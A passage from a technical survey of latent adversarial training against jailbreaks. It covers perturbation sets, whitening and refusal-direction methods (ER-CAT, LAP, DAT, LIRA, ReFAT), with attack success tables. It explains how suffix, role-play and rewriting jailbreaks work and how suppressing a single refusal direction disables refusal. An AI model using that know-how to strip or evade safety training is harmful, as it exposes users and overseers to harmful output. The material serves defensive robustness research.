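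That limit is probably pessimistic because it takes into account activations that no text can produce. In a decoder-only model, the usual design for chatbots, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the first position can therefore have at most 100,000 different activations at each layer. A ball around one of them contains infinitely many points, and prompts can produce almost none of them.

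A ball that is too small to contain the activation shifts real prompts cause is not a relaxation of that set. If its radius is 6 and a jailbreak shifts the activations by 9, the ball leaves out the jailbreak's shift while including many that no prompt causes. Training on the ball might still protect against the jailbreak if the model learns something that also applies to larger shifts, but that protection would come from generalization, which the containment argument doesn't explain.

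### Attacks that add tokens

Many jailbreaks leave the request unchanged and append a string of tokens. In a decoder-only model, the added tokens can't affect the activations of the tokens before them. If a 20-token suffix follows a 15-token request, the induced shift is exactly zero at the first 15 positions in every layer. The attack works through the next 20 positions, where the plain prompt has no activations to compare with, so the shift is undefined and we can't ask whether the perturbation set contains it. A backdoor trigger at the end of a prompt raises the same problem.

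Chat prompts usually end with fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. These tokens come after the adversarial suffix, so the suffix changes their activations, and a developer can measure the change by comparing them with the same tokens' activations in the prompt without the suffix. Training on perturbations that cover this change isn't enough to protect against the suffix, because the model can also attend directly to the suffix tokens while it generates the answer.

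A developer could instead add 20 neutral tokens to the plain request and let the adversary perturb those too. Both prompts would then have 35 tokens, and the containment argument would hold again if the set allowed enough movement at the added positions. Strictly, this covers only 20-token suffixes. Jailbreaks that rewrite the request as a story or a role-play also tend to change its length, and it is less clear how to match their tokens with the original ones.

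### Unperturbed layers below the cut

The argument also depends on $g$ getting all its information about the prompt from the perturbed activations, which often isn't the case. When a model generates an answer, each layer attends to the prompt's activations as they enter that layer. Suppose the adversary perturbs the activations at the prompt's tokens after layer 16, but not those at the answer's tokens. In the first 16 layers, the answer's tokens still attend to unperturbed prompt activations. The model can detect from these that the request is harmful, and training may teach it to rely on them.

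A real jailbreak changes the prompt from the first layer on. If $a(x)$ stands for the prompt's activations below the cut, training covers the combinations on the left, while the attack produces the one on the right:

$$g\big(f(x)+\delta,\; a(x)\big) \qquad\qquad g\big(f(x)+s,\; a(x')\big)$$

Even when $s$ is in the set, training never pairs it with $a(x')$. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens and start at layer 8, which leaves roughly the first eight layers clean.

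Perturbing every position, including the answer's, closes the gap, because everything above the cut then depends only on perturbed activations. The perturbation set must then also contain the attack's shift at the answer's tokens. Perturbing only the prompt's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, also closes the gap, because an answer token has the same embedding whatever the prompt was.

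The perturbation ball around a word's embedding covers a jailbreak that replaces that word only if the ball reaches the replacement's embedding. A ball that large may also include words that make the request harmless, and the model should not refuse those versions of the request.

### Shifts that move and losses that stay hidden

Containment has to hold for the trained model. Casper and colleagues train $f$ as well as $g$, so the shifts that prompts induce change during training. A jailbreak that moved the activations by 5 before training might move them by 7 afterwards, which would take it outside a ball of radius 6. We therefore can't tell whether the final set contains known jailbreaks by measuring the original model, for example by measuring how far they move its activations along the refusal direction. Freezing the layers below the cut keeps every prompt's shift the same, but then only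 the upper layers can learn the defence. Attackers can still look for new prompts that work on the finished model.

The other half of the argument requires a low loss for every member of the set, and training doesn't establish that either. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, and training averages the losses over prompts. If 990 of 1,000 prompts have a loss of 0 under attack and the other ten have a loss of 5, the average is 0.05, yet the model refuses those ten less than 1% of the time. A request that wasn't in the training data also has its own perturbation set, which no adversary has searched.

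The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores how to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic behaviour without searching for an input that causes it. For LAT, the closest thing to a proof that perturbation training protects against attacks on the input applies to a much simpler kind of model.

### A theorem for linear transformers

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies why continuous adversarial training (CAT), which is LAT applied to token embeddings, helps against jailbreaks made of ordinary tokens. Fu and Wang can't solve this problem for a real language model, so they replace it with a problem that has an exact solution.

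In their version, each prompt is a small regression problem. It contains $N$ examples, each with an input vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$ for which the model must predict $w^\top x_q$. The hidden weights $w$ differ between prompts, so the model must infer them from the examples. Doing this without changing the model's own weights is called in-context learning. The model has a single layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax that ordinary attention uses to turn scores into proportions. Before this layer, a trainable matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into an embedding.

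During training, the adversary can move every example's embedding by up to $\epsilon$. This is a product set, with a separate ball for each example. The test attack happens in a different place. The attacker changes the raw inputs of the last $M$ examples, each by up to $\rho$. The robust risk $\mathcal{R}$ is half the squared error under the worst such attack, averaged over prompts. Fu and Wang prove that

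$$\mathcal{R} \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along each of its main directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given $W$, a larger training radius lowers the bound, while a longer or stronger attack raises it.

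The containment argument gives part of this result directly. Changing an input by $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$. If that is no more than $\epsilon$, the training adversary could have made the same change, so the robust risk can't exceed the adversarial training loss. The theorem also covers attacks that reach outside the ball, where the bound grows gradually with $\rho^2$. So, at least in this simple model, protection needn't stop suddenly at the edge of the ball.

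The formula for the trained model shows where the robustness comes from. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, a single singular value $\sigma$ and many examples, the model's prediction is

$$\hat{y} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \epsilon^2}\; w\,x_q$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a radius of 1 makes the model predict half the correct value, and a radius of 2 makes it predict a fifth. The model resists tampered examples by responding less to all examples, which makes it less accurate on untampered ones.

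Several assumptions limit the theorem:

- The model minimizes a surrogate loss, which is an upper bound on the true adversarial loss. This avoids the weakness of PGD, since the surrogate accounts for every permitted perturbation, but it may be far too pessimistic.
- Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps from a special starting point at which most of the attention weights are zero.
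- The embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. This is a mild condition by analogy with language models, whose vocabularies are much larger than their embeddings.
- Fu and Wang call the test a suffix attack, but it alters examples that are already in the prompt and adds none. It doesn't address the problem of new positions.

The $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term is a bigger problem because no choice of radius makes it smaller. In the full version of the bound, it equals the average squared value of the correct answer. A model that always predicted zero would have a robust risk of half that, so the theorem can't show that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt.

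Training can also undo the effect of the radius by enlarging the embedding matrix $W$. Multiplying every singular value of $W$ by 10 changes the bound exactly as dividing $\epsilon$ by 10 would. This is the same loophole as when a model doubled its activations and halved the weights applied to them. The theorem doesn't prevent it. When solving for the trained model, the proof treats a term that contains $W$ as a constant, so it finds the best setting of the other weights for a given $W$.

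### Evening out the embedding matrix

Fu and Wang use the bound to modify CAT. The numerator grows with the large singular values, and the denominator shrinks with the smallest, so uneven values make the bound worse. If the attack term is negligible and the radius is 1, the fraction is 1 when the singular values are 1 and 1, but about 15 when they are 2 and 0.5.

Their method, embedding-regularized CAT (ER-CAT), therefore adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values around their mean $\bar{\sigma}$:

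$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{CAT}}(\theta) + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

They tested it on six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using a radius of 0.05 for each token. Four of the six attacks (GCG, BEAST, GCQ and AutoDAN) search for a suffix, which was 20 tokens long in these tests. DeepInception wraps the request in a role-play, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly. Each attack targeted 100 harmful requests, with five attempts per jailbreak prompt. They measured usefulness by having a judge model compare each model's answers to ordinary requests with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means equal quality.

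The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the six attacks, and the win rate:

| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
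| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. The evidence is strongest for Vicuna, which keeps far more of its usefulness with a small loss of robustness, and for Llama-2, whose attack success rate falls by more than half with little loss of usefulness. But on Llama-3.1 and Gemma, ER-CAT does slightly worse than CAT against attacks and also has a lower win rate, with a further drop of 16 points for Llama-3.1.

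It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the gains, because the adversarial loss has a weight of 0.5 in the CAT runs and 0.1 in the ER-CAT runs. The lower weight could by itself preserve usefulness. When Fu and Wang varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models, neither robustness nor usefulness followed a clear trend. They suspect that their optimizer, which rescales gradients, hides the effect. The natural comparison would be a run with an adversarial-loss weight of 0.1 and no penalty.

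Ordinary CAT can protect against attacks that its perturbation set doesn't contain. Training perturbed the tokens of the harmful request and added no new ones, whereas the suffix attacks leave the request's embeddings unchanged and add 20 tokens. The strict containment argument therefore gives no guarantee against suffix attacks, but GCG's success rate on Vicuna still fell from 84.6% to 12.6%. The success rate of PAIR, which depends on rewriting, fell from 64.4% to 7.8%.

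Some of that protection may come from a general reluctance or inability to answer. Mistral became very hard to jailbreak, but its win rate also fell from 91% to 16%. Protection is also far from guaranteed. The 12.6% on Vicuna is an average over single attempts. With five attempts per prompt, GCG succeeded at least once on 31% of requests.

### From linear transformers to large models

Fu and Wang argue that their simple model is a fair stand-in for a language model, citing experiments in which linear attention shared properties with ordinary attention. They also point out that a language model's embedding lookup is effectively a matrix multiplication, as in their model. These are reasonable grounds for using the theorem as a source of ideas, but weak grounds for applying its bound to a chatbot, which has dozens of layers and reads discrete tokens. The attacker's goal also differs. Any error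 counts as damage in the regression problem, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a particular kind of harmful answer, and a model can become less accurate in many ways without complying.

The theorem shows that training on perturbed embeddings can limit the damage from changes to the input, even changes the training adversary could not make. It also gives a reason to judge a radius relative to the scale of the vectors it perturbs. A developer can't use it to determine how large a radius a real model needs. The theorem and the experiments both concern embeddings, so neither is direct evidence about perturbing layer 8 or layer 16.

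## Should the set be a ball, or follow how activations really vary?

Most LAT recipes use a Euclidean ball because it has only one radius to choose and makes the projection step in PGD easy. The choice also comes from image recognition, where it makes sense to treat all pixels alike because, as Casper and colleagues point out, they have similar distributions of values. Activations may not have similar distributions, and Sheshadri and colleagues call the ball "arguably unnatural" for them because they vary more along some directions than others.

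Suppose activations at some layer have a standard deviation of 4 along a wide direction and 0.1 along a narrow one. A shift of 4 along the wide direction is routine, since many ordinary prompts produce activations that far from the average. A shift of 2 along the narrow direction is 20 standard deviations, and perhaps no text could cause it. Yet a ball of radius 3 includes the shift of 2 but not the shift of 4.

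### Deriving the whitened ball

The remedy is to measure each part of a shift against the natural variation in its direction. Take a sample of $n$ activations $h_i$ from one layer, with mean $\mu$, and compute their covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top = U \Lambda U^\top$$

The factorization on the right is principal component analysis (PCA). The columns $u_j$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions, ordered from the most variable to the least, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance $s_j^2$ along each. Whitening divides the part of a shift along each direction by the standard deviation there, which gives new coordinates $z_j = u_j^\top \delta / s_j$. The length of $z$ is the whitened length, also called the Mahalanobis distance:

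$$\|z\| = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(u_j^\top \delta)^2}{s_j^2}} = \sqrt{\delta^\top C^{-1} \delta}$$

In the example, the shift of 4 along the wide direction has a whitened length of 1, and the shift of 2 along the narrow one has a whitened length of 20. A whitened ball of radius $\rho$ contains every shift whose whitened length is at most $\rho$. In the original coordinates, it is an ellipsoid that extends a distance $\rho s_j$ along each direction $u_j$.

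PGD needs little change. The adversary searches over $z$, shrinks it to length $\rho$ whenever it is longer, and converts it to $\delta = U\Lambda^{1/2}z$ before adding it to the activations. With plain gradient steps in $z$, movement along each direction is proportional to the variance there, so if the loss is equally steep in both directions, $\delta$ moves 1,600 times as far along the wide direction as along the narrow one. An adversary that takes few steps may therefore barely explore the narrow directions, even where the set permits it.

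Whitening makes the radius easier to interpret. For a linear safety score with weights $w$, the worst drop is $\rho\sqrt{w^\top C w}$, where the square root is the score's standard deviation over the sample. A radius of 3 therefore lets the adversary move any such score by up to three standard deviations. That radius is still small compared with the spread of whole activations. For 4,096-dimensional activations, the root-mean-square whitened distance is 64 between an activation and the average, and about 90 between two unrelated activations.

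### Choosing the sample

The set depends on which text is in the sample. Suppose that harmful and harmless requests have average activations 10 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group along the line between them. If the sample contains only harmless requests, moving from one average to the other has a whitened length of 10. If half the sample is harmful, the gap between the groups counts as natural variation, so the standard deviation rises to 5.1 and the whitened length falls to just under 2. With an even mix, the whitened length can't exceed 2, however far apart the groups are. A developer who whitens with harmless text alone could therefore exclude the movement that a jailbreak needs, because it would look extremely unusual.

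*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes a separate covariance matrix for each layer from 600 prompts, 300 from a collection of harmful requests and 300 from ordinary instructions. It uses these matrices to compare directions in activation space, not to train an adversary. A sample of 600 can show variation in at most 599 directions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, at least 3,497 directions would therefore appear to have no variation, and a distance that divides by variance would be infinite for any movement along them. The paper uses the usual fix, which is to add a small constant to every variance. Its constant is 0.001, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.03 in the directions with no variation in the sample. In a perturbation set, the choice of this constant would affect most of the space.

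*TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks while a model writes its answer, measures whitened distance within a smaller PCA subspace and keeps separate averages and covariances for benign and malicious activations. It measures from the centre of each group, whereas a LAT ball is centred on the prompt's own activation. This difference matters for prompts that are already unusual, because an activation that starts two standard deviations from the average along some direction can end up five away if the set allows a move of three.

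### Clipping and scaling each neuron

The clipping that Casper and colleagues used limits where a perturbed activation may end up. If $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest natural values in the batch, the permitted set is roughly

$$\big\{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; m \le f(x)_k + \delta_k \le M \text{ for every neuron } k\big\}$$

The paper's wording suggests that it clips every neuron to the same range, from $m$ to $M$. If so, clipping is a weak restriction, because a neuron that normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1 could move as far as the most active neuron in the batch, if the ball allowed it. Separate limits for each neuron would be stricter, but they would form a box, which ignores how neurons vary together.

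Casper and colleagues tried an alternative distance measure that multiplies each neuron's perturbation by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in the batch, with a floor $\alpha$ so that neurons with little variation could still be perturbed. (As printed, their formula applies the floor to the scaled perturbation, $\max(\delta_k\sigma_k, \alpha)$, which would turn every decrease into an increase. They probably meant a floor on $\sigma_k$.) The measure made no clear difference on an image classifier, a text classifier or the chatbot Llama-2-7B.

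This is weak evidence against whitening, because scaling each neuron separately ignores correlations. If two neurons each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, scaling them separately changes nothing, and the set stays a circle. But their standard deviation is 1.41 along the direction in which they move together and 0.1 along the direction in which they move apart, so the set whitened with PCA is a thin ellipse. Casper and colleagues also ran each method with several radii and compared the best trade-offs, which would hide any difference that changing the radius could offset. They did not test jailbreaks.

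### Whitening in an unlearning experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues tried full PCA whitening on a different problem, making Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They started with a method called Who's Harry Potter, which trains the model on a version of the books with generic names and details. They added a penalty for predicting the original text well and called the result WHP-C. In the LAT version, an adversary perturbs the activations to make the model predict the original text, and the model is trained not to predict it despite the perturbation.

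For the whitened set, they ran PCA on activations from the original and generic texts. They hoped the adversary would then work with coherent features of the subject that preserve a passage's meaning but affect whether the model recognizes it as Harry Potter. In the same experiment, they also switched to training a rank-64 low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights.

The table compares the two set-ups. Familiarity is a score from 0 to 1 based on GPT-4's judgment of how much knowledge of the books the model's text reveals, so lower is better. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of general ability.

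| Training | MMLU | Familiarity: in Spanish | With a jailbreak | With a plot summary | With an excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP-C | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| WHP-C with LAT, ordinary ball | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| WHP-C, with adapter | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| WHP-C with LAT, whitened ball and adapter | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

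The two LAT models have almost the same MMLU score, 0.439 and 0.440. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the whitened version unlearns less but gives up less general ability, which holds only when each model is compared with its own baseline. LAT with the ordinary ball lowered MMLU by 1.7 points and cut familiarity by about half to two-thirds on three of the four tests. LAT with the whitened ball and adapter raised MMLU by 0.8 points but cut familiarity by only 4% to 19%.

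The whitened adversary may have been too weak, or the adapter may have left the model less able to respond to it. A run with the adapter and an ordinary ball would help separate these explanations, especially if both sets were tried at several radii. Until then, the case for whitening is theoretical. Whitening still seems worth testing, because the ball's treatment of wide and narrow directions is arbitrary and the extra computation is small.

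### From natural variation to meaning

Natural variation is only a rough guide to what an attacker's prompt can do, so a developer could limit the change in meaning instead.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows how close this is to whitening. It describes small rewordings of a text with coordinates $u$, and uses two embeddings, which are vectors that represent the text. A proxy embedding measures how much the meaning changes, and the target model's embedding measures the effect of the attack. If $J_P$ and $J_M$ are the matrices of their rates of change, the attacker's problem for small rewordings is

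$$\max_u \|J_M u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J_P u\|^2 \le \tau^2$$

The solution rescales the directions so that each uses the same amount of the meaning budget, then finds the one that moves the target most. Suppose one kind of rewording moves the proxy by 1 and the target by 2, while another moves them by 0.1 and 1. For the same change in meaning, the second moves the target five times as far. This is whitening based on change in meaning instead of natural variation, and it has the same weakness. If some rewording doesn't change the proxy at all, the budget doesn't limit it, so the developer has to remove that direction or add a constant, as before. The analysis also assumes that paraphrases vary smoothly near a text, which is presented as a local approximation, not a fact about language.

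### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) train with a constraint meant to preserve meaning, so that a model answers equally well however a user words a question. They began by measuring how far paraphrases move activations, using 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. At layer 20 of 40 in Llama-2-13B, the drop in answer quality for each question's worst-answered paraphrase tended to be larger when that paraphrase's activations were farther from the original question's. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36.

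They also found that the distance from the original to the worst paraphrase was larger than the average distance between paraphrases. That comparison is less convincing, because paraphrases written by one model may resemble each other more than they resemble the original. The distance from the original to an average paraphrase would have been a better baseline.

Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), reverses the usual inner problem. An ordinary adversary does as much damage as it can within a fixed distance. The LAP adversary moves as far as it can within a fixed amount of damage:

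$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |J_\delta - J_0| \le \tau$$

Here $J_0$ is the model's loss on a good answer without the perturbation, $J_\delta$ is the loss with it, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Fu and Barez reason that a true paraphrase shouldn't make the right answer much less likely. PGD can't easily project onto this set, so they use a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price $\lambda$:

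$$-\|\delta\| + \lambda\big(|J_\delta - J_0| - \tau\big)$$

The adversary alternates between adjusting $\delta$ to lower this expression and updating $\lambda$, which rises when the loss has increased by more than $\tau$ and falls otherwise. The model then trains to give the good answer with $\delta$ applied. Some training examples don't use the adversary.

A judge model compared each answer with GPT-4's answer to the original question. The table gives the win rate, in percent, averaged over paraphrases and on the worst paraphrase of each question. The Llama-2 results use only 40 questions.

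| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning: average | Worst | LAT: average | Worst | LAP: average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.39 | 1.44 | 14.98 | 2.04 | 15.48 | 1.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.62 | 0.01 | 12.06 | 1.38 | 14.05 | 1.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13.24 | 0.04 | 13.81 | 2.50 | 14.08 | 4.01 |

LAP has the best average on all three models, but the gains over LAT are small, and on Llama-3 it does no better than LAT on the worst paraphrases. To test the constraint, Fu and Barez removed it by fixing $\lambda$ at zero. On Llama-3, the average fell from 17.94 to 16.68 and the worst case from 4.98 to 1.56. However, the full method's scores in this test are well above those in the table for the same model and benchmark. The averages differ by about 2.5 points, which is unexplained and twice the effect of removing the constraint.

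The constraint also probably did little to limit the perturbations. They grew steadily over the eight search steps to about the same length whether $\tau$ was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and $\lambda$ stayed close to 0.1, so the number and size of the steps probably limited them instead. The perturbations in these plots were no longer than about 0.35, whereas the worst paraphrases in the earlier measurements were typically 10 to 35 from the original. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the "latent paraphrases" look much smaller than real ones.

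LAP's constraint would exclude every successful jailbreak if a developer applied it unchanged to training against jailbreaks. The good answer to a jailbreak is a refusal, and the adversary has to make that refusal less likely, but the constraint keeps the loss on it almost constant. The developer would need to measure meaning in a way that doesn't depend on whether the model refuses.

### Moving the centre of the set

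Changing the shape of the set around each training prompt may matter less than choosing better prompts. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that existing methods search thoroughly near a small collection of prompts but miss natural ones elsewhere, such as the same request in the past tense or in another language.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful answer, it can fill in the prompt that might have come before. The procedure has four steps:

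1. Take a harmful answer from a training collection and generate 1,000 prompts that could lead to it.
2. Try the prompts on the model being trained, and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful responses. This yields 1,600 prompts in total.
3. Perturb the embeddings of each prompt to make the harmful answer more likely and a refusal less likely.
4. Train the model to refuse under the perturbation, with a KL penalty on ordinary prompts.

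DAT has no effective distance limit. Hu and colleagues set the radius to 10 million and limit the search by its number of steps, 20 for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B. With unlimited movement, any prompt can in principle turn into any other of the same length, so the true worst case would hardly depend on the starting prompt. The generated prompts help only because the search is short and stays near them.

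Hu and colleagues support the method with a bound. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and $\kappa$ is the average total variation distance between the real prompts behind a harmful answer and the generated ones, then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{real}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{generated}}| \le 2M\kappa$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the average worst-case loss. With $M = 5$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. The theorem assumes a value for $\kappa$ and doesn't establish one. It also compares the real prompts with everything the diffusion model might generate, whereas training uses 16 prompts selected for their success.

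The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. The last column gives the share of requests from XSTest, which checks for over-refusal, that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
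| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Perturbations and generated prompts protect against different attacks. Perturbing a fixed collection of prompts stops nearly all scrambled requests but leaves the model open to inpainting, while training on generated prompts alone protects against inpainting but not scrambled requests. DAT keeps most of both benefits and has the same XSTest score as CAT, the continuous adversarial training it builds on. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, the XSTest score fell from 54.4% with CAT to 46.4% with DAT, while the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded fell from 93% to 18%.

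The size of the gain depends heavily on inpainting, which generates prompts the same way the training procedure does. The test requests came from another collection, so the gain isn't simple memorization, but it might be smaller against natural prompts from other sources. The main results don't include the past-tense or translated requests that motivated the work.

The number and quality of the prompts both mattered. Raising the number of prompts per harmful answer from 1 to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues matched the models for compliance, training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective left the success rate at 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt.

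### An adversary that edits early layers

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, abandon distance as a limit on perturbations. When they attacked a model by changing its embeddings without restriction, the embeddings that succeeded had almost the same length and direction as the originals. If the length stays the same and the cosine similarity is 0.99, an embedding has moved by only 14% of its length. A ball would have to be very small to exclude such attacks. But these measurements ignore how embeddings naturally vary, so the same attacks might be large in whitened distance.

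Their method, LIRA, trains a model to represent a harmful instruction as it would represent a similar one that leads to a safe answer. An extension called AdLIRA adds an adversary that changes weights in the first third of the layers. Write $\phi$ for those weights, $P_0$ for the original model's predictions and $P_\phi$ for the current ones. The adversary minimizes

$$\underbrace{\text{KL}\big(P_0 \,\|\, P_\phi\big)}_{\text{harmful examples}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{KL}\big(P_0 \,\|\, P_\phi\big)}_{\text{benign examples}}$$

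In the harmful examples, the original model complies, for instance because the developers installed a way around its safety training. The left term therefore rewards the adversary for restoring harmful answers that the defence has blocked, and the right term penalizes changes to normal behaviour. In effect, the perturbation set contains the activation shifts that edited early layers can produce while the model still works normally on benign prompts. This limit is soft, because a large enough gain on the harmful examples can outweigh some damage to behaviour on benign prompts.

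This avoids LAP's difficulty with jailbreaks because the constraint applies to different prompts from the ones under attack. It also discourages scrambling the network, since that would ruin benign answers too. The same edited weights process every prompt, so the adversary can't tailor a separate shift to each one, as it can when the set is a ball.

The defence trains the middle third of the layers. For jailbreaks, it makes five updates for each update by the adversary and repeats this cycle ten times, saving the activations the adversary produces. It then trains on the saved activations for 25 steps in the middle layers and 25 in all layers.

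On Gemma 2 9B, Easley and Farquhar tested jailbreaks with PEZ, which searches for a 60-token prefix or suffix. Given ten tries per request, PEZ succeeded on 57.1% of requests with the released model, 19.0% with LIRA and 1.5% with AdLIRA. An attacker with full control of the embeddings succeeded 95.3%, 75.0% and 49.2% of the time, respectively. The AdLIRA model refused none of the benign test requests and lost 0.2 points on MMLU. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, adding the adversary cut the success rate of embedding attacks from 18.1% to 9.6% but increased the drop in MMLU score from 2.3 points to 5.9.

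LIRA's adversary clearly adds protection, but the experiments can't show whether its constraint is better than a ball. Easley and Farquhar criticize LAT for relying on distance but don't include it among their jailbreak baselines. A direct test would keep LIRA's defence and replace the edited early layers with an ordinary PGD adversary.

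## Should the set be narrowed to directions known to matter?

A ball around an activation of 4,096 numbers lets the adversary move in 4,096 independent directions, and most of them probably have little to do with refusing. A developer who knows which directions govern refusal could build the perturbation set from those alone. Training would then need little or no search, and the adversary could move much farther than would be safe in a ball. But a real attack might use a direction the developer left out.

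### The refusal direction

The refusal direction separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. The usual way to estimate it is a difference of means. Researchers run $n$ harmful and $m$ harmless requests through the model, record each request's activation $h(x)$ at its last token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h(x)$$

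If the harmful requests average $(6, 3)$ and the harmless ones $(2, 0)$, then $r = (4, 3)$, which has length 5. Averaging should cancel whatever varies from one request to the next, such as wording, and leave what separates the two groups. It works less well if the groups differ in more than harmfulness. For example, if the harmful requests were mostly about hacking and the harmless ones about cooking, $r$ would partly represent computers.

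Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that adding one direction to the activations of the chat models they tested made the models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

### Do jailbreaks push against it?

For LAT, the direction matters only if prompts can move activations along it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They applied four jailbreak methods to 400 harmful requests: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written templates. For each method, they kept the prompts that succeeded and computed the average induced shift at the last token of the user's turn. (Comparing only the last token avoids having to match up prompts of different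 lengths.)

All four average shifts pointed against the refusal direction much more than chance would predict, in every layer except the earliest. The jailbreaks made harmful requests look more like harmless ones.

However, an average can hide shifts in other directions, because these may cancel out across the collection of prompts. Even a shift that clearly aligns with the refusal direction can include a lot of other movement. If its cosine similarity to that direction is 0.5, only a quarter of its squared length lies along it.

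Yu and colleagues also reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the activations' component along the refusal direction at its average value for the original harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working. This fits the idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing that component, but doesn't prove it. Raising the component can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so it might also stop a jailbreak that had worked in some other way.

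### ReFAT: a perturbation without a search

Yu and colleagues turned the finding into refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). It replaces PGD with a formula. For half of the harmful examples, chosen at random, the perturbation at each affected layer $\ell$ is

$$\delta_\ell = -r_\ell$$

and the model trains to refuse anyway. For the other half, there is no perturbation. In the small example, a harmful request at $(7, 2)$ moves to $(3, -1)$, and the average harmful request lands exactly on the average harmless one. For Llama-3, the perturbation covers the last three-quarters of the layers.

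The perturbation set therefore contains only zero and $-r$, and a network that withstands both may still fail at a point between them.

The method recomputes $r$ every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, so the perturbation grows if training scales up the activations. With a fixed radius, training could weaken the perturbation's effect just by scaling up the activations.

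The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The attack columns show success rates. The last column counts the passes per training step, both forward passes, which compute outputs, and backward passes, which compute gradients. CAT is the method that perturbs token embeddings.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | MMLU | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 65.9 | – |
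| Refusal training only | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 65.0 | 1 / 1 |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 65.0 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 63.8 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 65.2 | 1.5 / 1 |

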